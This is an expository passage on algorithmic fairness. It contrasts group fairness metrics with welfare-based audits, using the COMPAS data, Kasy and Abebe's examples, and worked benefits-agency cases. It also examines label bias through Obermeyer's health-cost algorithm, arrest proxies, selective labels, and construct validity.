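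They see three faults in such a standard. It permits any inequality that follows from merit, although merit may come from unequal schooling or, as with the women in the example, from earlier discrimination. It covers only decisions inside the algorithm, so it counts against an employer who favours people because they are worse off in other parts of their lives. And it compares group averages, which can match while people within a group fare very differently. JDI's *Fairness in AI-Assisted Decisions* (2026), a brief for Canadian policymakers, also objects to judging the model alone, because human judgment and institutional rules shape what happens to people.

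One of Kasy and Abebe's three examples concerns affirmative action. In a labour market, each worker is either productive or not and belongs to either an advantaged or a disadvantaged group, and the four combinations are equally common. Advantaged workers start with an income of 1, disadvantaged workers start with nothing, and a job adds 1. The employer can see who is productive. At first the government pays a subsidy of 1 for each disadvantaged worker hired, and then it abolishes the subsidy.

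| Type of worker | Income with the subsidy | Income without it |
|---|---|---|
| Advantaged, productive | 2 (hired) | 2 (hired) |
| Advantaged, unproductive | 1 (not hired) | 1 (not hired) |
| Disadvantaged, productive | 1 (hired) | 1 (hired) |
| Disadvantaged, unproductive | 1 (hired) | 0 (not hired) |

With the subsidy, all the advantaged workers hired are productive but only half of the disadvantaged ones are, so the employer violates predictive parity. Without the subsidy, everyone hired is productive and the violation disappears, but the variance of income rises from 3/16 to 1/2. If welfare is the square root of income, so that an extra unit of income counts for more when a person has little, average welfare falls from 1.10 to 0.85.

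The example leaves out the people who pay for the subsidy. Average income falls from 1.25 to 1 because the employer hires fewer people, so part of the welfare loss comes from lower average income, not from inequality. A full comparison would include the taxpayers and the employer, and the method allows this.

In another example, an employer at first sees only each applicant's group, and hires everybody because both groups are productive enough on average. Once the employer can see individual productivity, it hires only productive people. Predictive parity improves, but incomes that were equal become unequal.

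The remaining example is a case of infra-marginality. An employer hires everyone whose productivity is at least 1, and average productivity among those hired is 2 in one group and 1.5 in the other. A law then requires equal averages, and the employer complies by no longer hiring the less productive half of the second group. The variance of outcomes rises from about 1.24 to 1.61. Corbett-Davies and colleagues would also oppose this law, but mainly because it excludes workers who are worth hiring.

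Hedden could accept all three examples and reply that the employer's predictions are fair and that the government should address unequal incomes through taxes. Kasy and Abebe would answer that any decision system helps reproduce or reduce inequality, so its designers cannot leave inequality to others. The disagreement depends a good deal on whether the government will actually impose such taxes.

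### Jail time under three sets of scores

Kasy and Abebe then used the COMPAS data from ProPublica. They treated a score above 4 as the decision, a new arrest within two years as merit, and days in jail as the outcome that matters to the defendant. They estimated the score's effect on jail time with a causal forest, a machine-learning method that lets an effect differ between kinds of people. They included race, sex, age, juvenile record, earlier offences and the degree of the charge as variables.

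They then calculated jail time under three sets of scores. The "affirmative action" set subtracts one point from each Black defendant's score and adds one to each white defendant's. The status quo set leaves the scores unchanged. The "perfect predictability" set gives 10 to everyone with a new arrest and 1 to everyone else.

| | Affirmative action | Status quo | Perfect prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
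| Precision, Black and white defendants | 67% and 55% | 64% and 60% | 100% and 100% |
| Average days in jail, Black defendants | 49.1 | 53.0 | 65.9 |
| Average days in jail, white defendants | 36.9 | 29.5 | 42.9 |
| Racial gap in days | 12.2 | 23.5 | 23.0 |
| Average days in jail, all defendants | 44.2 | 43.6 | 56.7 |
| Width of the middle half of the distribution, in days | 23.8 | 25.0 | 59.9 |
| Standard deviation of log jail time | 1.81 | 1.89 | 2.10 |

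The scores improve from left to right by the standard of predictive parity, as the gap in precision shrinks from 12 points to 4 and then to zero. Kasy and Abebe report that inequality rises at each step, both between and within racial groups, but their figures support only part of this. The racial gap in jail time nearly doubles from 12.2 to 23.5 days between the first two scenarios, then stays near 23. The relative gap narrows at the second step, since Black defendants spend 80% more time in jail than white defendants under the status quo and 54% more under perfect prediction. The spread in jail time among all defendants grows at both steps, but Kasy and Abebe give no separate figures for the spread within each race.

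Compared with the status quo, affirmative action reduces the average time Black defendants spend in jail by 3.9 days and increases it for white defendants by 7.4 days. This narrows the racial gap by about 11 days, but about two-thirds of the change comes from keeping white defendants in jail longer, and average jail time across all defendants rises slightly. The policy therefore reduces inequality but might not improve welfare.

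The perfect-prediction scenario also changes more than accuracy. The court flags 48% of defendants, against 49% under the status quo, yet the average stay rises by 13 days, perhaps partly because every middling score becomes a 10 or a 1. The 48% suggests that Kasy and Abebe used the two-year file that contains too many reoffenders. With perfect scores, the court flags only people who would have reoffended. Many people would consider this the main advantage of better prediction, but measures of spread do not reflect it. The figures also leave out people whom a released defendant might harm.

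All the estimates of jail time assume that scores are as good as random among defendants with the same recorded features. This assumption fails if something unrecorded, such as the details of the offence, influences both the score and the judge. In lecture slides from early 2026, Kasy calls it "Not credible, but useful for illustration". The simulation shows that a fairness metric and a measure of inequality can move in opposite directions on realistic data, but its estimates of how much jail time a change to COMPAS would cause are unreliable.

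### How well a decision-maker must predict

Kasy (2024) develops the critique in *Algorithmic Bias and Racial Inequality*, a literature review that opens with two invented cases. In the first, a company promotes the employees whom an algorithm expects to add most to profits. It passes over two Black employees, Lakisha and Jamal, because, based on the data, they seem more likely than their colleagues to have children or care for elderly relatives. An economist testifies that the algorithm does not discriminate, because it maximises profits as intended. In the second, a university partly corrects for the underrepresentation of minority students by using different admission cut-offs for different groups. After a rejected white applicant complains, an auditor concludes that the university is biased, because it treated applicants with the same predicted grades differently.

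Kasy thinks both verdicts follow from a "fairness paradigm", which defines bias as a departure from the decision-maker's legitimate goal. A "welfare paradigm" would be based on how promotion or admission affects the people concerned, with more weight on those who are worse off, and could well reverse both verdicts.

One might object that the metrics conflict with each other when base rates differ, and that they often cost the decision-maker money. If so, they can hardly all express the decision-maker's interests. Kasy replies that these conflicts disappear as the decision-maker comes closer to the best possible result, and proves it using regret (R). Regret is how much worse the decision-maker does than someone who knew every outcome in advance:

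R = (1 − c) × share of people wrongly passed over + c × share of people wrongly flagged

The gap between two groups' false positive rates then has an upper limit:

|FPR in A − FPR in B| ≤ R / min(c, 1 − c) × (1 / share of people who are in A without the outcome + 1 / share who are in B without it)

In the proof, low regret implies few mistakes overall, and few mistakes in a large group mean a low error rate. Two low error rates must be close, because the gap between them is at most their sum. The same reasoning limits the gaps in true positive rates and in precision. Kleinberg and colleagues proved a limit on approximate equality, and Kasy's result complements it by showing that nearly perfect decisions come close to satisfying the metrics.

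The decisions have to be nearly perfect for this limit to be useful. The agency wrongly passes over 130 of its 2,000 claimants and wrongly inspects 420, so its regret is 0.7 × 0.065 + 0.3 × 0.21, or about 0.11. The limit on the gap in false positive rates is then 183 percentage points, which rules nothing out because the gap cannot exceed 100. To guarantee a gap under 5 points, regret would have to fall below 0.003, which would allow about 20 needless inspections if the agency missed no overpayments. The limit is also weakest for small minorities, because the last term grows as a group shrinks.

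Real systems are far from this. In ProPublica's table, the COMPAS flag was wrong for 35% of Black and white defendants combined. Kasy lists reasons decisions fall short, including mismeasured outcomes (such as a health algorithm that used cost as a stand-in for need), past decisions that determine whose outcomes are observed, and small samples. The agency has none of these problems. Its scores are exactly right and its cut-off is the best one for its aim, but the facts it has do not determine who has an overpayment.

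So a decision-maker can do as well as its information allows and still have large gaps in error rates. The metrics then do not simply restate its interests. Hardt and colleagues' lender, for example, gave up about a fifth of its maximum profit under equalised odds. Kasy's charge seems right about the inequalities the metrics allow, which are those that follow from merit, but exaggerated about what the metrics require. He also suggests that algorithmic bias may not be a central cause of racial inequality, to the extent that firms maximise profits and predict well, but predicting well, at least, is a demanding condition.

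### Whether concern for welfare could justify the metrics

*Algorithmic Fairness and Social Welfare* (Liang and Lu, 2024) tests whether a person who cared about welfare would choose these metrics, which would help justify their use. It uses the "veil of ignorance", a thought experiment in which people choose the rules of society before they know who they will be. A cautious person dislikes inequality because they might end up badly off. For example, if welfare counts by its square root, two people with 2 each are better than one with 1 and one with 3.

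In their example, a doctor knows only which of two equally large groups a patient belongs to. Suppose 80% of the first group need treatment and 20% of the second do. Anyone behind the veil who wants the right decision would treat everybody in the first group and nobody in the second, which gives 80% of patients in each group the right decision. Equalised odds rules this out. Because the doctor knows only the group, equal error rates require the same chance of treatment in both groups, and whatever that chance is, only half of all patients get the right decision. Treating only the first group already serves both groups equally well, and the loss from equalised odds grows as the chooser becomes more averse to inequality.

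Liang and Lu prove this more generally. They compare a designer who maximises accuracy subject to equalised odds, equal false positive rates, equal false negative rates or demographic parity with someone who chooses by welfare from behind the veil. Provided that not everyone wants the same decision, any such pair will choose differently for some population. They can still agree about many other populations. If 80% of both groups needed treatment, for example, both would treat everyone. The proof also relies on a doctor who knows nothing about patients except their group, and some people object to decisions made on that basis however well they turn out. Liang and Lu allow for this objection, writing that the metrics may not be misguided but need a different justification.

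Heidari, Ferrari and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Behind a Veil of Ignorance*, proposed welfare-based measures for judging algorithms, arguing that the people a system affects care about risk and how well off they are, as well as equality. Hu and Chen (2019), in *Fair Classification and Social Welfare*, found that bringing a system closer to a parity metric can make every group and the decision-maker worse off. Equal screening rates for diabetes likewise lowered the welfare of patients in every group.

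### A welfare-based audit

Kasy and Abebe describe a procedure for auditors who want to measure consequences. Suppose budget cuts mean the agency can visit only 250 of the 500 people in group A whose score is 0.4. Half live on €900 a month and half on €1,600, and an inspection delays payments, which costs a household €100. The agency has been visiting the poorer half and is considering switching to the better-off half.

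The auditor first makes moral choices about which outcome matters, how to combine it across people, and which population counts. Here the outcome is monthly income, the social objective is the average square root of income, and the population is the 500 people.

Next, the auditor works out how much each household's outcome contributes to the objective. Statisticians call this contribution the influence function. For an average of square roots, it is the household's own square root minus the average.

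The auditor then estimates how a visit changes that contribution for each kind of household. A visit lowers a poorer household's contribution from √900 to √800, a loss of 1.72, and a better-off household's from √1,600 to √1,500, a loss of 1.27.

The auditor then compares the two policies. The chance of a visit falls from 1 to 0 for the poorer half and rises from 0 to 1 for the richer half. The auditor multiplies each change by the effect of a visit and averages the results over the 500 people. The gain is 0.22, as the average square root of income rises from 34.14 to 34.36. If the 500 people were 1% of a town and the auditor wanted the average gain for the whole town, the auditor would multiply 0.22 by 0.01.

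The change would not affect any of the usual metrics. The agency makes the same number of visits in group A and, since everyone concerned has a risk of 0.4, expects to find the same number of overpayments. An auditor who doubts that people will agree on an objective can report the effect on every percentile of the outcome, as Kasy and Abebe suggest, so that readers can apply their own objectives.

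Estimating the effect of a visit is the hard part. The auditor needs to compare people with the same recorded facts, some of whom the agency visited and some of whom it did not, for reasons unrelated to their incomes. An experiment allows this comparison, as does an algorithm that decides partly at random, if the auditor has all the facts it used. Kasy notes that a strict cut-off does not, because everyone with the same facts gets the same decision. The agency could solve this by choosing some of its visits at random.

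For objectives such as the variance, the method is an approximation that works only for small changes in policy, and the COMPAS scenarios involved large ones. For objectives that are simple averages, Kasy's review describes a more direct approach, in which the auditor predicts each person's welfare with and without the decision and averages the predictions using the new policy's probabilities as weights.

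Kasy (2024), in *The Political Economy of AI*, warns that an algorithm does not account for effects that nobody measures, and that this matters more the better the algorithm optimises. He compares this to paying teachers by their pupils' test scores, which encourages them to teach to the test. The warning also applies to audits, because jail time is recorded but a defendant's fear of losing a child usually is not.

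### Implied welfare weights

Kasy and Abebe also use the model in reverse, starting from a policy and calculating the welfare weights that would make it the best one. These weights specify how much a small gain to each person counts. Normally an analyst chooses them first and then calculates the best policy. If acting costs c, a decision-maker who acts for some kind of person must give that person's gains a weight greater than c divided by the effect of acting. If the decision-maker does not act, the weight must be less than this ratio.

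Suppose a training place costs €1,000, and the employment office gives places to recent graduates but not to the long-term unemployed. Training raises a graduate's yearly earnings by €2,000 and a long-term unemployed person's by €4,000. The office's rule makes sense only if it values an extra euro of earnings at more than €0.50 for graduates and less than €0.25 for the long-term unemployed. If training raised the earnings of the long-term unemployed by only €800, the office could value their extra euro at anything up to €1.25, so the rule would be compatible with valuing both groups equally.

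Kasy and Abebe describe such weights as a measure of people's effective social power. The weights help show what a policy does in effect, but they do not reveal anyone's motives. The office may have trained its algorithm to pick people likely to find work soon, without noticing that graduates would have found it anyway. The weights are also only as reliable as the estimated effects, and in most cases, including this one, the data give a range for each weight rather than a single number.

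### Who chooses the social objective

This kind of audit needs a social objective, which the method does not supply. *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning* (2025) assigns the choice of weights to a social planner, who may be "a real or fictitious entity". When the planner is fictitious, the analyst in practice chooses the weights without being accountable to voters.

Convenience can influence the choice of welfare measure. *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation* (2026) evaluates ways of allocating resources by the total welfare they produce. The paper acknowledges that this measure rates a population in which half the people have a welfare of 1 and half have 0 as highly as one in which everybody has 0.5. Two alternatives, multiplying everyone's welfare together or using only the worst-off person's welfare, would fall to zero if a single person had none. That makes them hard to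 combine with differential privacy, a technique that prevents a published result from depending much on any one person's data.

*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) still compares groups, but by the benefit that people get from decisions, using several standards from political philosophy. An egalitarian standard requires equal average benefit, a maximin standard requires the best possible result for the worst-off group, and a sufficientarian standard requires every group to be above some threshold. A prioritarian standard gives extra weight to groups that are worse off. These standards can conflict. If one rule gives two groups an average benefit of 10 each and another gives them 12 and 20, only the first rule meets the egalitarian standard, but the second is better under the maximin standard. All of these standards use group averages, so they can miss inequality within a group.

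Kasy acknowledges that the welfare framework is not neutral. It excludes the libertarian view that any outcome of voluntary exchange is just, and views that put national greatness or cultural achievement above the people who live in a society. He calls the standard idea of discrimination implicitly libertarian because it comes from the work of Gary Becker, who judged employers against the decisions of profit-maximising firms in competitive markets. Libertarians might accept the label but deny that it is a fault.

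For Kasy, the more important issue is who has the power to set the objective. In a talk on machine learning and economics, Kasy gave the example of fertility programmes in low-income countries. A programme that minimised births could use forced sterilisation, whereas one that maximised women's autonomy would look entirely different. No check for group bias would reveal that the first goal is wrong. In *The Means of Prediction*, a book for general readers, Kasy (2025) argues that those who control data, computing infrastructure, expertise and energy choose the objectives of AI systems. Kasy calls the usual definition of bias "an ideological obfuscation" because it promotes profit in the name of disadvantaged groups. The book proposes democratic control by the people whom the decisions affect, but gives no detailed plan for the institutions.

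The labour economist David Autor (2026) reviewed Kasy's book favourably and called its central claim, that the real conflicts over AI are between people with different interests, "almost self-evidently correct". He expects its appeals to representative democracy to draw some derision, given the state of Western democracies, but points to its other proposals, such as panels of citizens chosen by lot. He notes that Kasy does not fully settle whether the argument is about AI or about concentrated corporate power in general.

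The argument about ownership fits an employer better than a benefits agency, because the public already controls the agency, at least on paper, through the legislature that sets its aims. Claimants may still have little influence over those aims. *Disaggregated Interventions to Reduce Inequality* (2021) studies the case where the decision-maker already wants to reduce inequality, which removes the conflict between its objective and social welfare.

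### Discrimination as a wrong in itself

Judging algorithms by their effects on welfare may miss wrongs in how people are treated, which the metrics at least try to capture. Suppose that one employer in a town refuses to hire Black applicants, another refuses to hire white ones, and everyone ends up in a similar job with the same pay. Nothing is wrong according to a social objective based only on incomes, yet each employer has wronged the people it turned away.

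Kasy can answer that a social objective may include the belief that race, gender or parental status should not determine how well a person does. That belief covers lasting differences between groups, but this town has none. One could also count the humiliation of being turned away as a loss of welfare, but then an applicant who never learned the employer's reasons would have suffered no wrong. Kasy also argues that bias deserves study as one of the causes of unequal welfare, and the book accepts that it is "real and insidious". Both statements treat discrimination as a cause of harm, so they will not satisfy someone who thinks it wrong even when it causes no lasting harm.

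The affirmative-action scores create the opposite problem. They move some white defendants whom COMPAS had scored at 4 above the cut-off, and Black defendants whom it had scored at 5 below it. Such a white defendant could object, as Long would, that the court would have treated them better had they been Black with the same record. Kasy and Abebe present the scenario as an illustration, not a recommendation, but their measure of inequality does not account for that complaint.

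An objective can combine the two concerns. Kasy's review allows for a weighted average of the welfare of the people affected and the decision-maker's profits. Liang and Lu propose a more general form, in which a planner maximises some measure of benefit minus a penalty for unfairness. The planner can define unfairness as unequal welfare or as unequal error rates. A planner who thinks discrimination is wrong in itself could include it in the penalty, but would then have to decide how much welfare to give up to avoid it and how to detect it in the data. The metrics in the literature are still the obvious place to start when trying to detect it.

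## Audits that check the recorded outcome itself

A metric can help detect discrimination only if the records it uses are right. A visit to check for overpayment counts as needless if the file records none, so every error rate depends on the label as well as on the decision. Label bias occurs when the gap between the recorded outcome and the outcome that matters is larger for some groups than for others.

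Suppose half of the overpayments in group B never reach the benefits agency's records, perhaps because many people in that group work for cash and inspectors cannot trace the income. The agency visits the same people as before.

| Group B | Actual | As recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Visited, overpayment | 80 | 40 |
| Visited, no overpayment | 120 | 160 |
| Left alone, overpayment | 80 | 40 |
| Left alone, no overpayment | 720 | 760 |
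| Precision | 40% | 20% |
| False positive rate | 14.3% | 17.4% |
| False negative rate | 50% | 50% |

The agency treats both groups alike, but an auditor with these records would see visits in B succeed half as often as visits in A, and might conclude that the agency visits people in B on weaker suspicion.

The problem gets worse if the agency retrains its scores on the records. If the program can tell who belongs to group B, people there who used to score 0.4 now score 0.2, and those who used to score 0.1 now score 0.05. Nobody in B reaches the cut-off of 0.3, so the agency misses all 160 overpayments in the group, even though the new scores are perfectly calibrated to the records. Here the bias benefits people in group B because they avoid a burdensome visit, but if a high score brought help, they would lose that help.

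*Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) simulates this kind of bias by changing some of a disadvantaged group's positive outcomes to negative before training. This lowered the group's true positive rate on every data set and affected fairness considerably more than having few records from the group did. An agency with biased labels therefore gains little by collecting more records labeled the same way.

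### Cost as a stand-in for illness

The best-documented real case is a commercial algorithm that American health systems use to choose patients for care-management programmes, which give people with complex needs dedicated nurses and extra appointments. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million Americans a year. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (*Science*, 2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues audited the algorithm using the records of a large academic hospital.

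Unlike most outside auditors, the researchers had the algorithm's inputs, its scores, the label it was trained to predict and the patients' medical records. The data covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white insured primary care patients from 2013 to 2015. The algorithm used a year of insurance claims, excluding race, to predict each patient's total medical costs in the following year. The hospital automatically put forward patients who scored above the 97th percentile and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th.

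Obermeyer and colleagues compared Black and white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. At any given score, laboratory results and blood pressure readings also showed more severe diabetes, hypertension, kidney failure and anaemia among Black patients.

Costs, however, matched the scores in both groups. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost \$5,147 and white patients \$4,995. Black patients cost about \$1,800 a year less than white patients with the same number of conditions, so an accurate prediction of cost understates how ill Black patients are. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that this gap arises partly because poverty makes care harder to reach, even for insured people, and partly because of distrust and doctors' attitudes.

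To measure the disparity, Obermeyer and colleagues took the patients with risk scores above the 97th percentile and replaced healthier white patients with sicker Black patients from below that threshold, until the white and Black patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of the group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The increase doesn't predict what a better algorithm would do, because the swaps used information about illness that became available only after the algorithm had scored the patients. When the researchers trained new algorithms on three different labels, Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk 3% with total costs as the label, 21.0% with avoidable costs (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and 26.7% with the number of active chronic conditions.

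Doctors corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with the 18.3% expected if the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores.

### Which metrics would have caught it

A demographic parity audit would have suggested that the algorithm was biased against white patients, when it was actually selecting too few Black patients. Black patients made up 12% of the sample but 18% of those the algorithm put forward, so it chose them at about 1.6 times the rate of white patients. That rate was still too low, because Black patients had 1.9 active conditions on average, compared with 1.2 for white patients.

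Checking calibration against cost would have revealed almost no racial disparity. Comparing error rates in predicting high cost would also have been misleading, as in Corbett-Davies and colleagues' hospital example, where equalising false negative rates reduced the number of Black patients in the programme.

Obermeyer and colleagues found the bias by checking the algorithm's calibration against illness. Defenders of group metrics can fairly point out that this check is itself a group metric. The case counts against auditing an algorithm with the developer's own label, but not against comparing groups.

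Modenesi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?*, re-audited the synthetic version of the data that Obermeyer and colleagues released. They converted the cost score into a predicted number of chronic conditions, which was accurate on average (1.35 predicted, 1.36 observed). They sorted patients into five sets with similar medical histories. The prediction was too low by 0.78 conditions in one set, a third of the patients, who had hypertension and many earlier conditions. It was too high in the four healthier sets.

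The score disadvantaged Black patients in two ways. It was too low for everybody in one set of patients, which included 49% of Black patients and 33% of white patients. Within that set, it was too low for Black patients by a further 0.61 conditions. Comparing the two groups overall would have combined these effects, which need different fixes. Training on illness instead of cost reduced the overall gap between Black and white patients by 0.47 conditions, to 0.13. The data are synthetic, so these figures describe the released file, not the hospital's patients.

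### Arrest as a stand-in for crime

Courts have no equivalent of the medical record. COMPAS predicts new arrests, but judges worry about new crimes, many of which never lead to an arrest. Surveys suggest that white Americans use or sell drugs at least as often as Black Americans, but Black Americans are more than twice as likely to be arrested for drug offences. Many researchers have therefore checked risk scores against arrests for violence, because they think police have less discretion over those arrests.

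*On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) compared arrest rates by offender race in about 3.5 million violent incidents known to police in 16 states, each with one victim and one offender. Police made an arrest in 56% of the incidents with a white offender and 42% of those with a Black offender. The gap was wide for aggravated assault (62% against 44%) and robbery (36% against 19%), and small for murder and rape.

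Much of the difference came from where the crimes happened. Police in Memphis, where 89% of recorded offenders were Black, made an arrest in 26% of simple assaults. In Nashville the figure was 54%. Within each city, the rates were similar for both races. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that police may put less effort into crimes against Black victims, or that residents who distrust the police cooperate less. The data leave out unreported crimes and count most Hispanic people as white.

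So arrests for violence may understate reoffending among Black defendants relative to white ones, while drug arrests overstate it. ProPublica's label counted nearly any new arrest, so it included both kinds.

Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, worked out how much unrecorded crime could change the COMPAS findings, without assuming who committed it. If every Black defendant who reoffended was arrested, but 12% of the white defendants, about 294 people, reoffended without being caught, then both groups reoffended at the same rate. Based on ProPublica's counts, white defendants would have a false positive rate of 5% and a false negative rate of 37% if COMPAS had flagged all 294, or 29% and 60% if it had flagged none of them. The rates for Black defendants are 44.8% and 28%, so in either case they have a higher false positive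 rate and a lower false negative rate than white defendants.

Unequal rates of rearrest account for most of the gap in the recorded error rates, but the error rates would still differ if the groups offended equally often. COMPAS flagged 59% of Black defendants and 35% of white ones, and with equal rates of offending, decisions that differ that much cannot have equal error rates.

Northpointe's evidence is more fragile. COMPAS would fail a statistical test of calibration if just 20 white defendants with a score of 8 had reoffended unnoticed. That is the worst case, and the same 20 people spread over other scores would affect the result less. In sentencing data from Pennsylvania, a score seemed to overstate the risk of white offenders, but it could be calibrated if about 7% of white reoffenders had escaped arrest.

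### Outcomes that nobody sees

The agency's lack of information about claimants it never visits is an example of the selective labels problem, in which past decisions determine whose outcomes are recorded. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) illustrates it with bail. A court can observe whether a released defendant misses a court date or commits a crime, but not whether a jailed defendant would have done so if released.

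Suppose a bank used to demand stronger records from applicants in group B than from those in group A. Each group had 100 applicants who would have repaid, and the bank accepted all 100 in A but only the 50 with the best records in B. A new rule approves 80 of the 100 in A and 40 of the 50 past borrowers in B, so the true positive rate among past borrowers is 80% in both groups. But the rule approves only 10 of the 50 people in B whom the bank turned away, so the true positive rate for all 100 in B is 50%. Kallus and Zhou (2018), in *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data*, use "residual unfairness" for the unfairness that remains after a rule is adjusted for fairness on such data.

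Selection can also distort scores in favour of a group that has faced prejudice. *Bias In, Bias Out?* (2019) models police searches, where officers learn whether someone carries contraband only by searching. If they search Black drivers on weak suspicion, most of those searches find nothing, and an algorithm trained on the results gives Black drivers low risk scores.

Statisticians usually correct an unrepresentative sample by giving more weight to the people in it who resemble the missing ones. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, explain that this correction often fails even if the file holds everything the official knew. If judges never release a certain kind of defendant, the sample has nobody like them to give more weight to. They suggest filling such gaps with the experts' own judgement where experts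 agree consistently, which helps only if the experts are right. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* shows that when a judge saw something the file omits, in some cases the data can only narrow an algorithm's accuracy and fairness to a range.

A court can hardly release defendants at random, as a benefits agency can visit claimants at random, but some courts assign cases to judges more or less at random. *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination* (2022) describes how the economists Arnold, Dobbie and Hull used this. A lenient judge's defendants resemble other judges' defendants, but nearly all of them are released, so their conduct indicates how the people detained by stricter judges would have behaved. The economists could then compare how judges treated Black and white defendants who would have behaved the same way, which is the comparison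 equalised odds makes, and work out how much of the difference came from the judges' own bias. In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) welcomes newer methods by Ben-Michael and colleagues for evaluating an algorithm on data that human decisions have already filtered.

None of these methods corrects the label. Random visits would reveal overpayments below the cut-off, but inspectors would still miss cash income they cannot trace.

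### Testing whether a label measures the right thing

Psychologists and educational testers have long faced a similar problem, because nobody can observe intelligence or depression directly. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) applies their methods to algorithms. A construct is what one wants to know, such as a patient's need for care. Operationalising it means choosing a recorded quantity to represent it, such as cost. Construct validity is how well the recorded quantity captures the construct, and Jacobs and Wallach divide the evidence for it into seven kinds. The failures in the table come from their paper or are close to ones described there.

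| Kind of validity | What it requires | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Face | The measurements look plausible | A respected teacher's effectiveness score goes from 6 to 96 in a year |
| Content | The measure covers the whole construct and nothing else | Arrests omit many crimes and include false arrests |
| Convergent | It agrees with other sound measures of the same thing | A teacher with excellent reviews gets a low score |
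| Discriminant | It does not pick up something else | Care costs reflect access to care as well as illness |
| Predictive | It predicts related facts that are not built into it | Patients with equal predicted costs differ in health |
| Hypothesis | It fits what people already know about the construct | Students with low incomes but rich parents are healthier than income suggests |
| Consequential | Using it has acceptable effects | A British benefits system cut payments to people whose two monthly wages fell within one assessment period |

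Agreement between measures can be misleading. COMPAS scores would probably agree with scores from other tools that predict arrest, because the tools share a flaw. Jacobs and Wallach also treat fairness as a construct that people disagree about. On their account, ProPublica and Northpointe were measuring different ideas of fairness, and their argument over formulas hid a dispute about values from the people the scores affect.

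Coston (2026), in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, turns one row of the table into a statistical test. An algorithm passes if it predicts acceptable outcomes, such as law-school grades, clearly better than something it should not predict, such as race. The auditor first recalibrates the score separately for each outcome, then measures each person's prediction error on every outcome and checks whether the error for race tends to be larger. A failure is inconclusive, because the sample may be too small. Coston argues that a persistent failure should lead developers to reconsider their choice of target, whereas developers who see a gap in a fairness metric are tempted to adjust the output.

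On data about law students, a model that used test scores and college grades passed the test for gender but not for race. A second model, trained to hide race, did not pass either. But 93% of the students were white, so guessing "white" every time is right 93% of the time, while guessing whether a student's grades are above the median is right only about half the time. Recalibrating does not remove this difference, so the result for race is weak evidence about the models. The test seems more trustworthy when the outcomes are about equally common.

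Developers' own checks tend to be less thorough. In *Measurement as Bricolage* (2025), data scientists said they often judged a label by looking at how it classified particular cases, and admitted that this was not enough. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026) examines whether language models that write risk analyses estimate the outcome the decision calls for.

### Two assumptions about the records

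Which metric makes sense depends partly on how much one trusts the label. Friedler and colleagues (2016), in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, distinguish people's actual qualities, which nobody sees, from what is recorded about them. Under the assumption they call "what you see is what you get", the two are essentially the same. The rival assumption, "we're all equal", is that groups do not differ in their actual qualities, so any difference between them in the records comes from how the records were made.

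*Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (2018) formalises two assumptions, that the groups are equal and that the records are accurate, and identifies which metrics stop an algorithm from enlarging the real difference between groups under each. If the groups are equal, the real difference is zero, so demographic parity is needed. If the records are accurate, equalised odds is enough, because it keeps the gap in decisions no larger than the gap in outcomes. *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (2019) instead links trust in the records to equal calibration. Trusting the records therefore removes the main argument for demographic parity but does not settle the COMPAS dispute, in which both sides accepted the same arrest data.

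In the agency's altered records, 25% of group A and 8% of group B have an overpayment. Someone who trusts the records would think overpayments are about three times as common in A. Someone who assumes the true rates are equal would think about two-thirds of B's overpayments are missing from the records. The actual rate in B is 16%, so both are wrong by about the same amount. Fogliato and colleagues' findings on arrests suggest that real records are often like this, with errors that vary by offence and by city. Both assumptions are factual claims, and an auditor should look for evidence before adopting either.

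### How far a better label helps

Obermeyer and colleagues conclude that "label biases are fixable". The algorithm's manufacturer repeated their analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. Obermeyer and colleagues suggested replacing the cost label with an index that combined cost and health, and changing nothing else. The change cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) presents a method for choosing between labels early, which identified the less biased label in this case from the records of only 1,024 patients.

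In some fields, the recorded outcome is the one the decision-maker wants to predict. Corbett-Davies and colleagues call label bias perhaps the most serious obstacle to fair machine learning, but they point out that a lender wants to know who will fail to pay and can observe that outcome, at least among its borrowers.

In other audits, the better label may also be biased. A patient gets a diagnosis only after seeing a doctor, and Black patients in the hospital's data made fewer outpatient visits, so the count of chronic conditions may still understate their illness. *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* explains that records alone cannot show whether a difference between groups is real or comes from biased labels. Finding out usually takes medical experts, and sometimes a dedicated experiment. Modenesi and colleagues likewise stress that their re-audit worked only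 because a better outcome was available.

Researchers can measure how much a biased label distorts an audit when they also have trusted labels for the same cases. *Investigating Label Bias and Representational Sources of Age-Related Disparities in Medical Segmentation* (2025) did this for software that outlines structures in medical scans. The lower-quality labels were biased against younger patients, and audits that used those labels misstated the software's real performance gap between age groups, an effect the paper calls the "biased ruler". *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) looks for biased labels without a trusted set. Its method works best when the bias is moderate, and it can indicate bias but does not estimate the true error.

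*Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets*, a consensus statement, recommends that publishers of medical data explain who made each label and how, and flag labels at high risk of bias. Welfare agencies could do the same, since some, including Britain's, have trained fraud-detection systems on claims that contained any inaccuracy, including honest mistakes.

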